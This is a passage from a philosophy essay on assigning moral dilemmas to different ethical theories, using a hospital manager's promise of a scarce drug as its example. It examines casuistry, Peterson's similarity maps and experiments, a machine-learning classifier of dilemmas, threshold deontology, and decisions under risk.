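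One could discard judgments that come from a suspect source, but which sources count as suspect depends on one's moral view. Kahane and Caviola (2022) consider whether findings about the origins of people's intuitions about animals might debunk those intuitions. If people object less to harming pigs simply because of the pigs' species, a utilitarian will discard the judgment as a prejudice, while someone who thinks that species matters in itself will keep it. Each then tests her theory against judgments that she has already used the theory to select.

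A theory's track record might seem a more objective sign of its reliability. *Future-proof ethics* looks for a way to make decisions that will seem better in hindsight, after a lot of moral progress, than what conventional wisdom recommends. It examines the idea that utilitarianism, combined with concern for every being that can feel pleasure or suffering, offers a good chance of making such decisions. History provides some support for this idea. Jeremy Bentham argued in about 1785 that sex between men should not be a crime, while Kant condemned it as a violation of duty.

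But we can only score Bentham and Kant against our own moral opinions. Utilitarians helped form those opinions, so Bentham's high score could partly reflect his influence. Someone who thinks morality has declined since 1785 would score the two differently. A theory's record on criminal law is also little evidence of its reliability about promises, so we would need a separate record for each region.

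We could instead score theories by whether the people who followed them made others better off, which is the consequentialist's standard. *Maybe utilitarianism is more usefully a theory for deciding* openly accepts this standard. It suggests that utilitarianism sets the goal, and that other theories may have more value by utilitarian standards than utilitarianism itself. This makes good sense as a way to search for decision procedures, but a deontologist won't accept greater happiness as evidence that her theory was wrong.

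A looser test is whether a theory helps people with their problems. Guinebert (2020), in *How do moral theories stand to each other?*, compares moral theories to languages and argues that the problems they help to solve justify using them. People choose languages this way, and can usually agree on whether they were understood, but they agree less easily on whether someone has solved a moral problem. A consequentialist may think the manager solved her problem by keeping most of the patients alive, while a deontologist may think she only replaced it with another by breaking a promise.

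The remaining possibility is to compare the theories with one another. Surprisingly, three theories can be enough to work out how reliable each one is without knowing any correct verdicts. Statisticians use similar reasoning to estimate how often doctors are wrong when nobody knows the true diagnoses. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the chances that theories 1, 2 and 3 correctly say whether an act is permissible. Two theories agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, theories 1 and 2 agree in a share of cases equal to

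*a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

which rearranges to

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give matching equations, and combining all three gives

(2*p*₁ − 1)² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1)/(2*a*₂₃ − 1)

For example, if theories 1 and 2 agree in 74 per cent of cases, 1 and 3 in 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 in 62 per cent, then the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. So 2*p*₁ − 1 is 0.8, and theory 1 is right 90 per cent of the time. The same method gives 80 per cent for theory 2 and 70 per cent for theory 3.

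But 0.64 has two square roots, so the agreement rates fit equally well if the theories are right only 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. To rule this out, we have to assume that the theories are mostly right, which is a large part of what we wanted to test.

The independence assumption is also false. Philosophers have spent decades revising all three kinds of theory to handle the same examples, including Thomson's surgeon. If most people are wrong about some of those examples, the theories will share the mistake, and their agreement will make them look more reliable than they are.

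Disagreement is more informative, because inferences from it need neither assumption. If two theories disagree about whether an act is permissible, and the question has a correct answer, exactly one of them is wrong. So if they disagree in 40 per cent of the cases in a region, their error rates add up to at least 40 per cent, and at least one theory has an error rate of 20 per cent or more. This could help the manager find regions where she shouldn't trust both theories, but she still wouldn't know which one to distrust.

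## Assigning a case by its similarity to clear examples

When the manager sorted her case by scale, by public role and by four other features, she got conflicting answers. She could instead compare the whole case with examples she is already sure about, and follow the theory that governs the example it most resembles. She wouldn't have to pick one feature in advance, because she can consider all of them when judging overall similarity.

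### Casuistry

Casuists settle hard cases by comparing them with paradigm cases, in which there is little doubt about which principle applies and what it requires. Theologians used this method in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. For example, someone who was sure that charging a starving neighbour interest is wrong could ask whether a merchant who takes a share of the profits from a risky voyage is doing the same thing.

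Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended casuistry in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), partly because of their experience in the 1970s with a US commission on research ethics. Jonsen was one of its eleven commissioners and Toulmin worked on the staff. Congress had asked the commission when researchers may experiment on vulnerable people such as young children and prisoners. Jonsen and Toulmin wrote that the commissioners "saw things in much the same way" as long as they discussed particular judgments. According to a National Academies chapter on public moral discourse, Toulmin observed that the commissioners usually agreed "even about quite detailed recommendations", but not about the principles behind them.

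This agreement is some evidence that people can recognise the right answer to a case before they settle on a theory. But the evidence comes from a single group that had to produce joint recommendations, and from two participants who later defended casuistry. The agreement also creates a difficulty for the piecewise approach, because if eleven people accept the same rule about research on prisoners for several different reasons, their agreement doesn't show which theory governs cases of that kind.

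Jonsen set out the method in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*. The casuist looks at how the circumstances of a case fit together with general maxims, such as "keep your word". She then places the case in a series of similar ones and judges it by how it resembles and differs from a paradigm case. An unusual case can itself become a paradigm and change how people judge similar cases.

The manager could start at *n* = 1, where all three theories imply that she should keep her promise, and add patients one at a time until keeping it no longer seems clearly right. But she could equally start at *n* = 1,000, where nearly everyone would break it, and remove patients. Both series pass through *n* = 5, and she needs to know which end it is closer to. Critics of casuistry have likewise complained that people who begin with different paradigms reach different conclusions.

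### Peterson's map of moral cases

The philosopher Martin Peterson proposed a way to measure how close cases are. In *Moralens geometri* ("The Geometry of Morals", 2017), he says he thinks different philosophical problems call for different tools. His own tool is for applied ethics, which he takes to ask which acts we have the strongest moral reasons to think right, given limited and sometimes unreliable information. He doesn't think people can answer this by finding a decision procedure that matches the correct criterion of rightness, because nobody knows for certain which criterion is correct.

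Peterson developed the method for technology and engineering, where he uses five principles. Each gives a condition that an act has to meet to be right, in the cases the principle covers:

- **Cost-benefit:** no alternative has a larger surplus of benefits over costs, counting everyone affected.
- **Precaution:** people take reasonable steps against threats that are uncertain but not negligible.
- **Sustainability:** the act doesn't use up significant natural, social or economic resources in the long term.
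- **Autonomy:** it doesn't make the people affected less free or less able to govern themselves.
- **Fairness:** it doesn't create unfair inequalities among them.

To find out which principle covers a case, people first rate how morally similar pairs of cases are, from 0 (fully similar) to 7 (no moral similarities at all). A computer program then uses multidimensional scaling to place every case on a map so that the distances match the average ratings as closely as possible. Peterson compares this to measuring the distances between ten cities along the curved surface of the Earth and then drawing them on flat paper, which always introduces some errors.

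Adding more dimensions to the map can't remove every mismatch between its distances and the students' ratings. On average, Peterson's students rated cases 5 and 7 at 0.9 and cases 5 and 8 at 2.5. On any map that matched those two ratings, the distance between 7 and 8 could be at most 3.4, the length of the route through 5. But the students' average rating for 7 and 8 was 4.4, so moral similarity, at least as these students judged it, doesn't behave quite like distance.

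The next step is to find the paradigm cases, and Peterson allows two methods. In the first, which he calls *ex ante*, people choose a paradigm before they draw the map because they have good reason to think it is the most typical case for a principle. For precaution, he uses the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* despite several warnings about leaks. People can also start with several cases they are confident a principle covers and take the average position of those cases as the paradigm, which he calls *ex post*.

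Every other case goes to the principle with the nearest paradigm. This divides the map into Voronoi regions, each containing all the points closer to one paradigm than to any other. The boundary between two regions runs halfway between their paradigms. Within each region, only one of the five principles has any weight. Peterson took the idea from Peter Gärdenfors, who used it to explain how people learn concepts. For example, a child who can't define "bird" still calls a penguin a bird because it resembles a crow more than it resembles a typical fish.

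### From principles to theories

Peterson's five principles are mid-level, meaning they are more specific than an ethical theory but more general than a judgment about one case. People who hold different theories can accept the same principle. A utilitarian and a Kantian might agree that the people who launched *Challenger* should have been more cautious, the utilitarian because of the expected deaths and the Kantian because of what they owed the crew. The method therefore lets people work together without settling which theory is correct. It loses that advantage if each region of cases is assigned to a theory instead of a principle.

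Replacing principles with theories also means rejecting more of what a theory's supporters believe. Someone who limits the cost-benefit principle to its own region can still accept everything the principle implies. But consequentialism implies a verdict on every case, so someone who limits it to one region has to reject its verdicts everywhere else.

Paradigm cases are also harder to find. Nearly everyone thinks that a health ministry choosing between two equally priced vaccines should buy the one that prevents more deaths. But deontologists and virtue ethicists can agree, so this clear verdict doesn't show that consequentialism is the theory to use. A useful paradigm must be a case where the theories disagree but people are still sure of the answer. The surgeon who could kill one patient to save five is a good example for deontology, though Hare would say that consequentialism can explain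 people's certainty.

Similarity ratings may depend on a person's theory. A utilitarian who ignores side effects will think the surgeon's case is almost identical to the case of the driver who can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. A deontologist may think the two cases have little in common, because turning the trolley doesn't use anyone's body. The utilitarian and the deontologist would draw different maps, and each could find that the manager's case is closest to a paradigm of the theory he already held.

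### The manager's case on a map

Suppose the manager uses the method for theories anyway. She chooses the surgeon as her paradigm for deontology, a vaccination budget for consequentialism, and comforting a grieving friend for virtue ethics. From her ratings, the program puts the surgeon at (0, 0), the budget at (6, 0) and the friend at (3, 5). It also places three versions of her own case. The distance between two points (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) is

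*d* = √[(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²]

which gives these invented results:

| Manager's case | Position | Distance to surgeon | Distance to budget | Distance to friend | Nearest theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.12 | 4.74 | 3.81 | Deontology |
| *n* = 5 | (2.9, 1.0) | 3.07 | 3.26 | 4.00 | Deontology |
| *n* = 1,000 | (4.5, 0.5) | 4.53 | 1.58 | 4.74 | Consequentialism |

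At *n* = 1 and *n* = 1,000 she gets clear answers that most people would accept. At *n* = 5 she should keep her promise, but her case is only 0.1 to the left of *x* = 3, the boundary between deontology and consequentialism. When Peterson asked students to rate a single pair of cases, their ratings typically varied by about 1 point either side of the average. One person can't place her own case accurately enough for a difference of 0.1 to mean anything, even though crossing the boundary would reverse her decision.

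Her answer also depends on how she chooses the paradigm. Suppose she is equally sure that deontology governs the case of a judge who could convict an innocent man to prevent a riot. That case is very similar to the surgeon's, so the program puts it nearby, at (−0.8, 1). If she uses the average position of these two cases as her paradigm for deontology, it moves to (−0.4, 0.5). This is 3.34 from her own case at *n* = 5, while the budget is still 3.26 away, so she should follow consequentialism and break her promise. This result is odd because she has only found another case where deontology is clearly right, and hasn't changed her mind about her own case or about any similarity.

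The manager could instead keep both the surgeon and the judge as separate paradigms, which Peterson also allows, and draw one map for each. Her case belongs to deontology on the map with the surgeon. The judge is 3.70 away from her case, so on the map with the judge, the case belongs to consequentialism. *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?* (Verheyen and Peterson, 2020) suggests using the share of maps that place a case under a principle as a rough measure of how far the principle applies. Each theory would then apply to the manager's case to a degree of one half.

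### The experiments

Peterson tested whether people apply principles the way his method recommends. In the studies his book reports, philosophers and engineering students considered fifteen real cases. According to the publisher's description on the bookseller Akademika's site, people used the principles "roughly, but not exactly" as the method requires. In the largest study, 583 students at Texas A&M University chose a principle for each of ten cases. For each pair of cases, between 30 and 52 of these students also rated how similar the two were.

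Some of the results support Peterson. For *Challenger*, 89.5 per cent of the students chose precaution, which he considers about as close to unanimity as a student survey can get. In almost every other case, the majority also chose the principle whose region the case fell in, though two cases that most students assigned to precaution fell in the regions for sustainability and fairness. This agreement partly results from his method, because he calculated the paradigms from the students' choices of principle. Better evidence comes from a separate study of 240 philosophers, whose similarity ratings were nearly the same as the students'.

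The philosophers agreed much less about climate change. Peterson treats a case about reducing greenhouse-gas emissions as a paradigm for sustainability, but Shea (2019), in *The Ethics of Technology*, a review of the book, points out that only 41 per cent of the philosophers applied that principle to it. Peterson suggested this might be partly because many of them were American, and Americans are generally sceptical about climate change. Shea doubts that professional philosophers reason like this. A simpler explanation is that many of them thought another principle mattered more, such as fairness to poor countries that have emitted little and will suffer most. Whatever the reason, 59 per cent of the philosophers did not choose sustainability, so the case is not a clear example of where that principle applies.

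Verheyen and Peterson later ran a more demanding test of the map with 475 engineering students, and analysed the responses of 392 after excluding those who failed attention checks or admitted to not trying. This time every student rated the similarity of all 45 pairs of ten cases, not just a few pairs. The cases included two intended as paradigms for each principle, on subjects that had little in common. The two for autonomy, for example, dealt with internet censorship in China and fracking in the United States. On a three-dimensional map, the two cases for each principle ended up close together, even among the 219 students who rated similarity before seeing the principles. Those students can't have rated cases as similar just because they had already given them the same label.

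For each of the ten cases, more students chose the intended principle than any other. Only 9 per cent chose it every time, but that is a demanding standard, since even someone with an 80 per cent chance on each case would get all ten right only about 11 per cent of the time. A more serious problem for the method is that the pattern mostly disappeared when Verheyen and Peterson used one paradigm per principle instead of two. On a two-dimensional map, they couldn't separate autonomy from fairness. A manager who draws a map with three paradigms and two dimensions should therefore expect little from it.

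### Similar in what respect?

In her review of Peterson's *The Ethics of Technology*, Shrader-Frechette objects that it makes no sense to ask how similar two cases are without specifying in what respect. One person may be thinking about fairness and another about the risk of catastrophe, in which case they are answering different questions, and averaging their ratings is like averaging one person's weight with another's height.

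Peterson replied that his critics were unfamiliar with multidimensional scaling. Researchers who use this method often don't specify the respects in which people should compare things, so that they can find out afterwards which ones people used. People can say that navy is more like sky blue than like red without anyone telling them to consider hue or brightness. Peterson also asked why we should expect people to be any better at rating cases along dimensions that a researcher has fixed in advance.

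The later experiment partly supports his reply. The average ratings were extremely stable, with a reliability of 0.99, which means that another group of similar students would produce almost the same averages. But the correlation between two individual students' ratings was only 0.29 on average in one version of the survey and 0.23 in the other. A standard formula shows how both can be true. If *r* is the average correlation between individuals and *k* is the number of people, then

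reliability of the average = *kr*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

With *r* = 0.29 and *k* = 173, this gives 0.99. Averaging over enough people produces a stable map even when they agree only weakly.

Verheyen and Peterson also checked whether individuals were using the same dimensions with different weights. They stretched or shrank each dimension of the shared map to fit each student, and found that the dimensions had more than negligible weight for everyone. It therefore seems unlikely that the students were all answering unrelated questions. But a stable average of 173 people's ratings doesn't show whether the manager's own sense of similarity is a good guide. Verheyen and Peterson acknowledge that they study what people believe, and that drawing moral conclusions also requires assuming that people's similarity judgments are reasonably accurate.

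Shrader-Frechette also objects to the descriptions people read, which were only 100 to 200 words long. The one about greenhouse gases covered sustainability but left out the costs and benefits of cutting emissions, the effects on poor countries, and the threat to people's freedom. She thinks a fuller description might have led people to choose other principles. Verheyen and Peterson accept a similar point about their own version of *Challenger*. They think that including figures for the cost of postponing the launch would probably have moved the case into a zone where cost-benefit also applies. The manager faces the same problem when she describes her own case, because "I promised a dying man his medicine" and "I have one dose and six patients" will remind her of different paradigms.

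### Why these five principles?

In *Martin Peterson*, another review of the book, Lokhorst (2018) asks why there should be five principles, and why these five. Peterson says that they are necessary and jointly sufficient for the ethics of technology, but Lokhorst finds no proof of this and argues that four or six paradigms would divide the map just as well. He suspects that the five are simply topics currently in fashion in engineering ethics, and lists well over a hundred virtues that could have served instead.

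The later experiment gives only a partial answer. The students could reply that none of the five principles applied, and they did so in at most 4 per cent of cases. But Verheyen and Peterson had selected the cases to fit the principles, so the low figure is unsurprising. They admit that the closeness of autonomy and fairness might be a reason to use four principles instead of five, and that other people could add cases and principles of their own.

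Adding a paradigm can also change the answer in cases with no obvious connection to it. If the manager added a fourth theory with a paradigm at (3, 2), her case at *n* = 5 would be only 1.00 from that paradigm and would leave deontology's region, even if she had never doubted that either deontology or consequentialism should govern it. The answer therefore depends heavily on her list of theories, and the map can't show whether that list is right.

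Verheyen and Peterson argue that no single principle could explain their data, because people's similarity ratings were spread along the scale. If people judged every case by Kant's categorical imperative, for example, they would rate all the cases that satisfy it as fully similar to each other and completely different from the rest. However, a person with a single principle can still see degrees of similarity. A utilitarian could think that two disasters are more alike if they cause similar numbers of deaths. The data therefore don't rule out a single theory, and they couldn't show which theory is correct.

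### Does weighing come back in disguise?

Peterson wanted a precise alternative to the four-principle method used in medical ethics, in which a doctor weighs the principles against one another in each case. He complains that talk of "weight" and "balance" quickly becomes vague when someone asks what it means. On his method, the manager doesn't weigh anything once her case is assigned to deontology.

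Shea thinks the method still involves weighing, described in other terms. One example is disagreement about which paradigm a case most resembles. To decide whether her case is more like the surgeon's or the budget, the manager has to judge how much the promise matters compared with the lives of four more people, which is the question she hoped to use the map to answer. Another example is what Peterson calls a filter. To make the cost-benefit principle respect people's rights, he suggests changing the description of a case or removing some options before counting costs and benefits, but someone has to decide when a right is important enough to remove an option. Shrader-Frechette finds the same problem in the wording of the principles, since a person can't apply them without deciding which precautions are "reasonable" and which inequalities are "unfair".

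Verheyen and Peterson largely concede the point, saying that their account doesn't capture the process of balancing and that similarity judgments describe the situation after the balancing is done. This makes the method useful for checking whether people are consistent. If the manager rates two cases as nearly identical but applies a different theory to each, she needs to explain why. The method is much less useful for deciding a case she is unsure about.

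Peterson holds that in cases in an overlap, or exactly on a boundary, rightness comes in degrees, so some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. If deontology and consequentialism each apply to the manager's case to a degree of one half, keeping her promise and breaking it are both partly right. He defends this "gradualist hypothesis" at length in a later book, *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023).

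Shrader-Frechette objects that a conflict between principles doesn't make every option partly wrong. If a fossil-fuel company appeals to its private costs and climate scientists appeal to fairness, she sees no reason to conclude that stopping climate change is "somewhat wrong", because the company may simply be mistaken. Andrić and Tanyi argue that degrees of rightness are unnecessary. Peterson worries that a plain verdict of "right" or "wrong" hides some of the considerations that matter, but Andrić and Tanyi reply that a theory can include them all in its full analysis of a case and still give a single overall verdict. The manager could break her promise because doing so is right, without qualification, and still recognise that the promise was a reason against it.

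Even if rightness comes in degrees, the manager still has to act. Shrader-Frechette quotes Peterson as saying that people in this position may choose at random, as long as each of the conflicting principles "gets its due". If the manager tosses a fair coin at *n* = 5, either five patients die or one does, for an average of three deaths. A consequentialist will object to the two extra expected deaths, and a deontologist will object that the first patient was promised the drug but gets only a 50 per cent chance of it.

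Peterson has since applied gradualism to whole theories without giving each one a region. Seidel (2026), in *How to make progress in moral theory?*, describes the resulting project, "gradualist dutilitarianism", as combining the claim that both consequences and deontological concerns make acts right or wrong with the claim that rightness comes in degrees. On this view, the promise and the deaths both count at every value of *n*, so the manager has no boundary to find. The view is a single theory with more than one basic consideration, closer to Ross's theory than to the piecewise approach.

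### A system that matches dilemmas to theories

A computer can also learn from labelled examples which theory goes with a case, without anyone rating similarities. Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, built a system of this kind, intended as a step towards AI systems that can explain moral judgments. It gives each dilemma three scores, α for consequentialism, β for virtue ethics and γ for deontology, with

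α + β + γ = 1

The possible scores form a triangle, which mathematicians call a simplex. A case at one corner belongs entirely to one theory, and a case in the middle belongs equally to all three. A dilemma with scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 would fall mostly under consequentialism and deontology.

The system then chooses among 15 more specific theories, five from each family. They include act utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and the ethics of care. Aijaz and colleagues assembled 450 cases, 30 for each theory. Most of the raw material came from online forums where people describe their own situations, and an expert helped them decide which theory each case illustrated. Where they couldn't find enough examples, they used the language model DeepSeek to write more. They also used DeepSeek to assign the α, β and γ scores because, of the models they tried, its scores were closest to those of human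 annotators.

The system picked the intended theory 88.89 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. It reached 77.78 per cent from the text alone. With details such as the severity of the consequences and the person's intention, but without the three theory scores, it reached 85.56 per cent. The three accuracy figures each match a whole number of correct answers out of 90, which suggests a test on 90 cases. If so, adding the theory scores produced only three more correct answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

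These results show that one can recognise the theories in how people describe a dilemma. When the system made a mistake, it usually confused theories from the same family, such as Aristotelian and Stoic virtue ethics, as one would expect if it had learned something about the theories. A hospital ethics committee might use such a system to notice a consideration it had missed, or to pick out cases that need longer discussion.

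But the labels can't show which theory is reliable in which region. Aijaz and colleagues labelled a case "Kantian" because it illustrated Kantian reasoning, not because they had established that Kantian ethics gives the right answer there. Some labels may also be too easy to guess. DeepSeek received an explanation of the theory each case should illustrate before writing it, so a dilemma about obeying God's commands probably contains words that reveal its label. The expert and the human annotators can help check that a label fits the text, but even 100 per cent accuracy would not show whether the recommended act was right.

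The scores also depend on a setting that Aijaz and colleagues chose. At first, the system spread probability fairly evenly across the theories in most cases, so they adjusted it to favour the leading theory more strongly. This lowered the average entropy, which measures how even the spread is, from 1.66 to 0.61. The adjustment therefore partly determines how far a dilemma appears to belong to several theories at once. Aijaz and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmark is small and doesn't reflect the mix of cases people meet in real life, and that the system just selects the best fit when theories conflict.

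If the manager's first patient described her decision on a forum, he would probably write about a broken promise, while one of the other five patients might write about how many people could live. The system could easily label the first account deontological and the second consequentialist, even though both describe the same decision.

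## Boundaries between theories

However the manager divides cases between theories, she has to switch from one theory to another at some number of patients. Philosophers have closely studied one such boundary, the point at which threshold deontologists let consequences override a duty. Suppose the manager sets her threshold at ten lives. She must keep her promise if breaking it would save ten people or fewer, and break it if doing so would save eleven or more.

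### Moore's dam

The legal philosopher Michael Moore set out the view in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), an article about an Israeli commission's report on the interrogation of terrorist suspects. As Larry Alexander summarises it in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), the best-known criticism of the view, nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, even if that would have the best consequences. But if enough lives are at risk, doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps mandatory.

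Moore compares bad consequences to water rising behind a dam, which holds all of it back until the level reaches the top. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Tyler Cook, 2017) reports that Moore sets this threshold so high that almost no real interrogator would face a case that reached it. Thomas Nagel suggested a threshold of fifty deaths for deliberately killing an innocent person. A threshold of ten is much lower, but breaking a promise is usually a lesser wrong than killing.

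Saul Smilansky objects that someone who lets sufficiently bad consequences override duties isn't really a deontologist. He would call her a pluralist, because she follows deontology up to a threshold and consequentialism beyond it. Cook replies that duties still come first in a theory where only disasters can override them. Supporters of the piecewise approach can accept Smilansky's description, since they propose using two theories, with a numerical threshold to determine which one applies.

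### Why ten?

The most common objection to threshold deontology is that any particular threshold is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* asks why the threshold for torturing an innocent person should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred or two thousand. Anthony Ellis made the same objection in 1992 with a series of cases, which Cook retells. In the first case, terrorists will kill one hostage unless we murder someone. In the next there are two hostages, and the number rises until the hostages are a plane carrying 400. A threshold deontologist thinks the murder is wrong in the first case and right in the last, so she has to explain where in the series it becomes right, and why there.

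Ellis thinks a threshold deontologist, who allows murder only when it would save enough lives, can't justify setting the threshold at any particular number. On her view, murder is wrong in itself, whatever its consequences, while the hostages' deaths matter as consequences the murder would prevent. Ellis concludes that the two considerations can't be measured on a common scale, so nothing could make 50 hostages enough to justify murder and 49 too few.

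One reply is that the threshold is vague, like the threshold for baldness. Some men are clearly bald, though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. Similarly, one life is clearly too few to justify breaking the promise and a thousand are clearly enough, even if no exact number separates them. This is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact number, but it doesn't explain why the verdict changes so much over a fairly short range. Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer (2025) reject the same reply in a parallel debate about how much of some property, such as rationality, a being needs to have moral status. In *Arbitrariness and the Threshold for Moral Status*, they argue instead that crossing the threshold makes a moderate difference to a being's status, not a radical one. If that is right, the exact location of the threshold matters less.

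Cook replaces the line with a range. In his example, murdering one person is forbidden if it would save fewer than 50, optional if it would save between 50 and 100, and required if it would save more than 100. Likewise, the manager might be free to choose when between eight and fifteen patients are waiting. A range fits people's uncertainty about the middle cases and, unlike the overlaps on Peterson's map, doesn't make either choice partly wrong. But Ellis's question about the line now applies to both ends of the range.

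Cook would find both by averaging a community's considered judgments. Alexander had already said that even if nearly everyone intuitively put the threshold at 56, he would want a deeper explanation of why that should settle the matter. Cook answers with a large concession, that threshold deontology is only meant to organise common-sense judgments and so its defenders needn't explain them. He also doubts that any single set of judgments about thresholds is correct across cultures, which allows the relativism that the piecewise approach was supposed to avoid.

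A more promising reply is to let the threshold vary with the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a sliding scale, on which it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. If the manager had only told the first patient "I'll see what I can do", three lives might be enough. If the patient had turned down another treatment because of her promise, it might take twenty. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore gives a similar answer to Alexander, who regards thresholds as alien additions that rescue deontology from counterexamples. Moore holds that the more stringent obligation prevails, so a threshold is the point at which another obligation becomes the more stringent one.

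The sliding scale explains why some thresholds are higher than others, but it can't explain why the whole set isn't twice as high unless we can compare the gravity of a wrong with a number of lives. If we can, the theory begins to look like consequentialism with extra weight on what the agent herself does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the two may give the same verdict in every case.

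### Moving a case over the line

Alexander's other objections concern what people could do near a threshold. He assumes that the police may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake.

In one case, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb. The police torture the terrorist's innocent mother until he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are then in danger, which is apparently too few to justify more torture, so the police have to stop, having tortured her to save one person. Cook replies that they should continue, because saving all 100 justifies the torture from start to finish. On this view, if the terrorist was only going to reveal 50 hostages, the torture was never permissible. This removes the paradox, but police who don't know how many hostages he will reveal can't tell whether they may begin.

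In another case, there are only 99 hostages. The police trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close to the bomb, which brings the number in danger to 100. They can then torture the mother, learn where the bomb is and save everyone. The man may even be better off, since the explosion might have injured him where he was before.

The manager could do something similar. With ten patients waiting, she must keep her promise. But suppose she withholds antibiotics from another man on the ward with a mild infection until he needs the scarce drug too. Now eleven lives are at stake, so she breaks her promise and saves all eleven. Cook would say that she wronged this man, as he thinks the police wronged the man in the wheelchair, and that seems clearly right. But it doesn't settle what a colleague should do if she instead takes over the ward that evening and finds eleven dying patients. If the eleventh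 life counts, a wicked act has changed the colleague's duty. If it doesn't, she has to let ten people die whom she would have been allowed to save if the eleventh had fallen ill naturally.

Alexander's last case raises a problem wherever the threshold is set. The police hold the terrorist's innocent brother and sister, and torture both because they aren't sure torturing one will be enough. The rule allows them to torture one person, but not two, to save 100, and Alexander asks whose rights they violated. The question is awkward for anyone who permits a limited amount of harm to equally innocent people, whether or not she uses a threshold.

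### A switch or a fixed cost

There are two ways to understand the manager's threshold of ten. On the first, it is a switch. Up to ten patients, the number of lives doesn't count against her duty at all, and from eleven onwards only consequences count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that threshold deontologists haven't settled how to reason above the threshold, and lists straightforward consequentialism as one option.

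On the other reading, the manager weighs the promise against lives, as in the model that a consequentialist and a deontologist could share. Here a single fixed moral cost, *K*, covers everything that counts against breaking it:

value of breaking the promise = *n* − *K*

Let *K* be 10. One of the ten is the first patient's own life, and if we ignore the loss of trust, the other nine represent the weight of her promise. She should keep the promise when the value is negative and break it when it is positive. At *n* = 10 the value is zero and she may do either. Otherwise, the two rules always give the same answer about what to do, but different answers about how bad it is to get it wrong.

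| *n* | Verdict | Cost of the wrong choice with a switch | Cost of the wrong choice with *K* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | A full breach of duty | 9 |
| 9 | Keep | A full breach of duty | 1 |
| 10 | Keep (either, with *K*) | A full breach of duty | 0 |
| 11 | Break | 10 lives | 1 |
| 12 | Break | 11 lives | 2 |
| 1,000 | Break | 999 lives | 990 |

Suppose that eleven patients are waiting, but the manager counts ten and keeps her promise to one man, so he lives and the eleven die. If her rule switches to considering only consequences at eleven patients, her mistake loses a net ten lives. If the promise instead has a fixed weight of nine lives, keeping it offsets nine of those ten, and the mistake is only as bad as losing one life. The fixed weight is like the matched column curves, while the switch is more like the two pipe formulas, which disagree widely where the flow becomes turbulent.

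Treating a broken promise as equivalent to a fixed number of deaths, *K*, also makes the arbitrariness objection much weaker. If the correct *K* is 11 and the manager uses 10, no decision will lose more than one life's worth of value. She doesn't need to explain why *K* is exactly 10, but she does need some reason to think it is nearer to 10 than to 50. If it were 50, breaking her promise at *n* = 12 would be a net loss equivalent to 38 deaths.

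People also have less reason to push a case over the boundary. If the manager considers her whole plan before she holds back the antibiotics, it would save only ten people who were already in danger, so its value is 10 − 10 = 0, minus the wrong she does to the eleventh man. Her colleague in the evening faces a value of 11 − 10 = 1, so the earlier wrong can still change the decision, but very little is at stake.

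### When the drug might not work

So far the manager has known how many people she would save. Suppose instead that eleven patients are waiting, but an eleventh of the supply may be too small a dose. Her staff think there is a 90 per cent chance that all eleven will survive and a 10 per cent chance that none will. The full supply would certainly save the first patient. If she breaks her promise and divides the supply, the expected number of people saved is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9.

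Whether this crosses a threshold of ten depends on what the threshold counts. If it counts the lives at stake, there are eleven, so the manager must break her promise. If it counts the expected number saved, she must keep it. If it counts the number she will actually save, there is a 90 per cent chance that she is permitted to break it, and she needs another rule for how sure she has to be.

The expected number of patients saved is probably the most natural measure, but a deontologist may not accept its implications. If 600 patients were waiting and the diluted drug had a 2 per cent chance of saving them all, the expected number would be 12. She would then have to break her promise, even though 98 times out of 100 the first patient would die and nobody would be saved.

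If breaking the promise counts as a fixed loss, the original gamble has a value of 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so the manager should keep her promise, though only just. The decision reverses when the chance of success passes 10/11, or about 91 per cent. At 92 per cent, the value of breaking the promise is 0.12. No hospital can estimate the strength of an untested dose that precisely, but it doesn't need to, because an error of a few percentage points would lose about a third of a life. With a switch based on expected numbers, breaking the promise at 90 per cent is a full breach of duty, while keeping it at 92 per cent means an expected loss of about nine lives.

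### Absolute duties and small risks

A strict deontologist accepts no threshold, however many lives are at stake, but she can still face these problems because she often can't be certain whether an act would break a duty. For example, the manager may have taken over from someone who kept poor records, and be unsure whether that person promised anyone the drug.

A strict deontologist can't forbid every act that might break a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that driving a friend to the airport carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. The deontologist also can't forbid only acts that are certain to break a duty, because people are almost never certain. The obvious compromise is to forbid an act when the probability that it breaks the duty reaches some level *t*, but this again raises the question of why *t* should be, say,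 0.1 per cent and not 0.2.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, found a deeper problem. Two skiers on different slopes will each set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Your moral theory requires you to shoot a skier who means to kill, but absolutely forbids shooting one who doesn't know about the danger. You can't tell which kind either skier is.

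Suppose that *t* is 10 per cent, and that each skier independently has an 8 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − (0.92 × 0.92) = 0.154

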